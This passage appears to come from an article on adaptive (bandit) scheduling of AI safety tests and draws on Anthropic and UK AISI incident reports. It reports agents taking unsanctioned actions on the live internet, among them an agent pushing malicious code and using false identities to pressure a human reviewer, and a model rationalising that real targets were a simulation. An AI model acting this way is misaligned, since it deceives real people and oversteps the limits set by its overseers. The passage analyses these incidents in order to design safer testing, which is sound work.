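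The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. Unlike Anthropic, it had deliberately given the agents internet access and had switched off the developers' misuse filters, to measure the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

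Faulty instructions made some of the tasks seem impossible to solve within the rules. This may have encouraged the agents to look elsewhere, but some did so even when they had what they needed.

Neither report mentions a bandit method or suggests that the test schedule caused the harm. They are relevant here because any scheduler, adaptive or not, controls how often such tests run.

### What field records can show

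An experiment with 1,000 runs would probably have missed what Anthropic found. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and at that rate 1,000 runs would have a 4% chance of including at least one. Field records also show problems that researchers seldom build into experiments, such as a misunderstanding with a partner or travellers who never arrive.

But the average rate is a poor estimate of the risk of any particular test. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from the same test, whose fictional company shared its name with a real website.

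AISI's incident involved nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. A bandit that treated each run as separate evidence would be overconfident about which model was riskier.

Anthropic's three models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and the newest model stopped. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging but points out that the comparison was not controlled. Each model faced a different task, which could account for the difference.

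The main weakness of all this evidence is the lack of comparison groups. A team could create one by randomly assigning some test campaigns to a bandit and others to an equal split. If an equal split finds 30 flaws per campaign on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the bandit finds 33, the team would need about 44 campaigns with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few teams run that many comparable campaigns, so field data may never clearly show gains as small as those of the best fuzzing schedulers over good fixed rules.

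### Limits on tests

A test budget limits how many tests a team runs, but not what each test may do to others. Suppose a team has 1,000 tests to divide among 12 categories, and in one category the agent takes an unsanctioned action on the live internet in 8% of runs, about the rate in AISI's evaluation. An equal split would give that category 83 tests, and about 7 of them would involve such an action. If a bandit's reward counted these actions as failures found, the bandit could increase its reward by giving the category more tests. With 600 tests, about 50 would involve an unsanctioned action.

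Adding a penalty for harm to the reward would not be enough, because the scheduler can only react to harm that somebody has noticed. Anthropic's first incident went unnoticed for about three months. AISI received an alert on 28 July, three days after its agents became active. A scheduler that started 100 of the risky tests a day would have started about 300 in that time, about 25 of them with unsanctioned actions. If monitoring raised an alert within an hour, only about four more tests would start before the team could stop the testing.

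The team should therefore restrict the tests before the scheduler chooses among them, just as privacy rules restrict which agents are eligible. The eligible set could include only tests with checked network connections and tasks known to be solvable. AISI now intends to justify internet access for each evaluation, monitor runs as they happen and check that tasks work as intended. The team should also limit how many risky tests run at once, and stop all of them after the first sign of contact with outsiders. One such event is enough to report and investigate, so there is no need to schedule tests to find more.

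These limits can also prevent testers from seeing harmful behaviour. AISI would not have seen its agents deceive real people if it had blocked their internet access. A simulated internet that records what agents try to do, like CART's simulated tools, could reveal some of the same behaviour without affecting anyone, unless the model recognised it as a test.
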